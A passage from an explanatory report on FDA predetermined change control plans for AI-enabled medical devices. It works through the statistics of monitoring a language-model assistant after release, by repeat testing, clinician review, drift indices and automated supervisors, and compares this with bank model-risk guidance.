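A device maker normally needs a new 510(k) clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the maker avoid this by having the FDA approve a list of future changes, and the tests for each, in advance. Covington notes that the agency accepted the first such plans in 2020, before any statute mentioned them. Congress authorized them in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

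The U.S. Code allows the FDA to approve a plan only if the device is safe and effective without the planned changes. A company therefore can't get a weak product authorised by promising to improve it. The Code also requires competitors who use the device as a predicate to rely on the version that the FDA originally cleared or approved, not one changed under the plan. This should slow the gradual expansion of language models' role that Steptoe expects.

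The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August. It replaced a December 2024 version. According to Baumhardt (2025), the main change in that earlier version was a title that covered AI in general instead of only machine learning. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, report that the August version covers all three FDA routes and explains when a change still needs a new submission.

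A plan has three parts, as Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, describes. For the sepsis score, they might look like this:

- Description of the changes: the manufacturer will retrain the score once a year on recent patients, with the same inputs.
- Methods for developing, testing and releasing them: it will test the new version on 10,000 hospital stays not used in training, and release it only if the AUROC is at least 0.85 and sensitivity hasn't fallen.
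- Assessment of their impact: retraining could improve the score overall but make it worse for pregnant patients, so the manufacturer will check them separately.

Crowell recommends planning for updates during product design because the marketing submission must include the plan. For devices with premarket approval, the statute also allows a company to add a plan later through a supplemental application.

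### UpDoc's plan

The FDA cleared UpDoc's insulin app together with a change control plan. The agency's summary refers to six categories of change but lists only five:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Default values and clinical definitions | The default target for fasting glucose; the maximum dose a clinician can set; which symptoms count as low blood sugar |
| Insulin products | Newly approved insulins; updated dose ranges |
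| Dosing features | Doses that depend on meals; sliding scales |
| User interface | Spanish and Mandarin; colours and layout |
| Ways of entering data | Apple HealthKit; new glucose monitors; voice commands |

Before releasing a change, UpDoc must run automated tests of single functions, of how the parts work together, and of existing features (regression tests). The app must pass all of them. The dosing logic must stay deterministic, imported data must match manually entered data exactly, and unit conversions must be error-free. Clinical experts review the changes, and UpDoc tests them with users when the risk warrants it. The company must also tell patients and clinicians what has changed.

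These are good requirements for a dose calculator, but with a language model, a 100% pass rate means little unless you know the number of tests. Suppose the app correctly records what the patient said in 99% of conversations. It would get through a 50-conversation test without an error about 60% of the time. An app that gets 99.9% right would get through a 500-conversation test about as often. A much better product would therefore be no more likely to pass if the company tested it on ten times as many conversations.

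Some of the planned changes could affect the conversation. Letting patients speak to the app in Mandarin, for example, would change more than the interface, because the model would have to extract glucose readings from another language. The published list does not include replacing the language model, so if UpDoc's supplier retires it, UpDoc will have to decide under the ordinary rules whether the replacement needs a new clearance.

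### Whether a plan could cover a new foundation model

UpDoc could probably write a plan for replacing its model, because a tester can check the glucose readings the model extracts. The company could set a maximum error rate and release a new model only if it stayed within that limit in every language the app supports.

The seller of the hospital assistant would find it harder. The seller can't describe how the next foundation model will differ, since the AI developer may not have built it yet, and could only list the tests that any replacement must pass. Innolitics has described a PCCP as "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved," which would fit this kind of plan well.

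But the seller's tests partly reflect the faults of the old model. If that model confused two drug names, the seller may have 100 test messages about them. The new model could get all 100 right and still have a fault that nobody has seen before, such as agreeing with patients who play down their symptoms. A plan for the assistant should therefore also require expert marking of a fresh random sample of recent messages, a few weeks of shadow deployment, and a way to switch back to the old model.

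It is unclear whether the FDA would accept such a plan. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency is considering options ranging from a note in the manufacturer's own quality records to FDA authorisation before the change. A note in the records seems too weak for a new model that writes medical advice, because no outsider would check the results before patients received the replies. But if every model update needs a new authorisation, sellers may keep using an old model after a safer one becomes available.

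### Repeating the original tests

Crowell lists three monitoring methods from the FDA's paper: repeating the benchmarks against thresholds set in advance, having clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs, and watching for drift. Drift is a change over time in inputs, users or the model that alters performance.

Repeating the original tests is the quickest way to evaluate a software change, and the seller could have results in days. Because both versions answer the same messages, the seller only has to look at the messages where their results differ. Suppose the old model fails on 10 of 1,000 messages and the new one fails on 20, including four that the old model also fails. The old model alone then fails on six messages, and the new one alone fails on 16. If the models were equally good, a split at least this bad for the new one would occur about 2.6% of the time.

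Innolitics has proposed running such a test every night. With a 5% false alarm rate, a nightly test would produce about 18 false alarms a year even if the model never changed, so the seller would have to set a stricter threshold or repeat the test before acting on an alarm. A fixed set of questions also can't reveal that the hospital has started treating transplant patients. Innolitics suggests having a model write new test cases for each site, but those would reflect only the model's predictions of what patients will ask.

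### Reading a sample of real drafts

Clinicians who read real drafts can notice changes in the patients as well as in the software, but it takes them longer. Suppose the assistant's error rate was 1% at release, and the hospital wants to know if it rises to 2%. If p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the new one, the number of drafts to review is about

n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

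The 1.645 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 790 drafts, or 16 weeks at 50 drafts a week. In that sample, the hospital would expect about eight bad drafts at the old rate and 16 at the new one. It would raise the alarm at 13.

This assumes the hospital knows the old rate exactly. If it estimated that rate from a sample of the same size, it would need about 1,800 drafts in each sample. It also shouldn't repeat the test every week on the growing total, because each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm. Statisticians have designed control charts for such repeated checks.

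Reviewers make mistakes too, and wrongly flagging good drafts does the most damage:

| Bad drafts the reviewer catches | Good drafts the reviewer passes | Drafts needed | Weeks at 50 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 790 | 16 |
| 80% | 100% | 990 | 20 |
| 80% | 99% | 1,980 | 40 |
| 80% | 95% | 6,200 | 124 |

In the last row, the share of flagged drafts rises only from 5.75% to 6.5% when the true error rate doubles. The earlier correction for imperfect graders removes the bias from the estimate but doesn't make this small difference easier to detect. It would take less work to have a second expert check every flagged draft, about three a week. If the second expert reliably clears the good drafts, the hospital's results will be close to those in the second row.

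Large changes are much faster to detect. If an update raised the error rate from 1% to 10%, the hospital would have about an 80% chance of noticing after reviewing 30 drafts, which takes less than a week.

Rare but dangerous errors are the hardest to monitor. A random sample of 50 messages contains about one urgent message. Even if experts review all 200 urgent messages that arrive each month, they will need four months to detect a rise in the rate of these errors from 1% to 2%. The pass mark worked out earlier for urgent messages was stricter, about 0.2%. To detect a rise from 0.2% to 0.4%, they would need about 4,000 urgent messages, which would take 20 months to arrive.

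### Watching for drift

A hospital can check for drift without having anyone grade the drafts. The FDA has asked for ways to detect changes in inputs and outputs, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*.

Banks often measure changes in inputs with the population stability index:

index = sum over groups of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

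Suppose transplant patients' messages rise from 5% to 25% of the total. The index is then

0.20 × ln(0.25 / 0.05) + (−0.20) × ln(0.75 / 0.95) ≈ 0.37

By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.25 is a large shift. The hospital would see the shift within days and could test the assistant on more transplant messages before enough bad drafts accumulated to show a higher error rate.

This index won't show whether the AI developer has changed the model, so the hospital should also track the outputs. It could measure how many drafts tell the patient to seek urgent care, how long the drafts are, and how much nurses edit them. None of these measures is an error rate. For example, nurses may edit less because the drafts have improved or because they have stopped reading them closely. The hospital can find out which by reviewing a sample of the drafts that nurses left unedited.

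### Automated supervisors

According to Innolitics, the FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. A second language model could read all of the hospital's roughly 2,300 messages a week. Even with the accuracy in the table's last row, it would read 6,200 drafts in less than three weeks, while a human reviewer who reads 50 a week would need 124 weeks.

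But like any model grader, the supervisor may become more or less accurate when the assistant's model changes. If it passes 94.2% of good drafts instead of 95%, the share of drafts it flags will rise by about as much as if the error rate had doubled. A small change in the other direction could hide a real doubling. The supervisor is therefore most useful for deciding which drafts an expert should read first. The hospital still needs experts to read a random sample that includes drafts the supervisor passed.

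### How well hospitals and banks monitor now

Monitoring has worked in at least one well-known case. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Finlayson and colleagues report that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, after covid-19 changed its patient population and the alerts became unreliable. But Michigan has unusual expertise in these models.

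In *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals*, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own data, but only 44% had checked for bias. The survey mostly concerned narrow models, which are easier to check than general purpose ones. A hospital could also answer yes if it had tested its sepsis score only once.

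According to MedTech Dive, the American Hospital Association told the FDA that some hospitals, especially rural ones, may lack the staff to monitor AI. It wants the agency to require manufacturers to monitor their products, and the American College of Surgeons also thinks vendors should do the monitoring. The FDA's 2026 paper likewise makes monitoring mainly the manufacturer's responsibility, with a possible role for hospitals, clinicians and payers, according to MedTech Dive. The manufacturer can see how its product performs across many hospitals, but it needs each hospital's help to find out what happened to the patients.

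Incident reports do not fill the gap. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) found the FDA's main database of device problems insufficient for judging the safety of AI devices. The database depends on someone recognising that a device contributed to an injury. If a patient has a heart attack three weeks after a reassuring reply from an AI model, her cardiologist may never see the reply. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' group, told the FDA that traditional reporting also rarely captures extra visits, extra tests and confusion about care.

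There is less public evidence about banks. In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34% said they understood it completely. A third of all AI uses came from outside suppliers. These figures don't measure monitoring, but a bank that only partly understands a product will have trouble deciding what to monitor.

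In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and other agencies describe ongoing monitoring as a check on whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change. They also call monitoring vendor models sound practice. The bank could likewise review the memo assistant again whenever the seller changes the model.

### Less evidence before release, more afterwards

The FDA is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device in return for more monitoring after release. Innolitics considers this the most important idea in the paper and argues that a study before release covers one version and one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures nobody could have predicted. Companies could also pay for more of the evidence out of sales, and some would otherwise run out of money before reaching the market.

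The first argument is sound, since even a good test before release will miss some faults. But Innolitics works for manufacturers, who would benefit from earlier sales, while patients would bear more of the risk. If the assistant's error rate doubled to 2% at release and the hospital took 16 weeks to notice, the assistant would write about 370 more bad drafts than expected across the roughly 37,000 messages received in that time. If nurses missed a fifth of those extra bad drafts, 74 would reach patients.

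The exchange also depends on monitoring that companies can't quietly neglect. Public Citizen, a consumer group, wants new monitoring requirements for generative devices. When the FDA earlier asked for comments on monitoring, the device industry group AdvaMed opposed "duplicative or prescriptive" new rules and preferred to rely on existing quality systems. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association argued that locked models may not need monitoring after release. That is doubtful even for a sepsis score, because the patient population can change even if the formula doesn't. If the FDA accepts less evidence before release but leaves monitoring largely voluntary, it can't be sure that monitoring will make up for the missing evidence.

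Lenz thinks the FDA may need new legal authority for the monitoring proposals. The current quality system rules require new verification after release when a device's design changes, but performance can drift even when the design stays the same. The FDA has said before that data collected after release could make up for some uncertainty about a device, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to accept this in practice.

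Recalls give some evidence of how long faults take to emerge. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) linked 60 of 950 authorised AI devices to 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. These recalls show that companies find some faults after release, though more testing beforehand might have caught some of them.

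Accepting more uncertainty before release in exchange for monitoring afterward makes most sense for errors that are common, mild and easy to see. If the hospital is unsure whether 1% or 2% of appointment replies contain a wrong date, it can find out within months, and patients will complain in the meantime. The exchange makes least sense for missed heart attacks, where even a review of every urgent message could take 20 months to reveal that the rate had doubled from 0.2%. The FDA could accept more uncertainty about errors like wrong dates and still require strong evidence before release on errors like missed heart attacks.

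SR 26-2 already gives banks a limited version of this arrangement by allowing urgent use of a model before validation is complete. The bank should then tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The bank is still expected to finish the validation, whereas the FDA could authorise a device with some questions that could be resolved only through monitoring. A bank also bears much of the loss from a bad lending model, while bad medical advice harms the patient.

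Limits on use could also work for the two assistants. The bank could start with 20 memos a week on loans under $250,000 and have a second officer check every figure. The hospital could start with appointment messages, keep the assistant's drafts on symptoms in shadow mode, and let nurses use those drafts only after experts had marked enough urgent cases.
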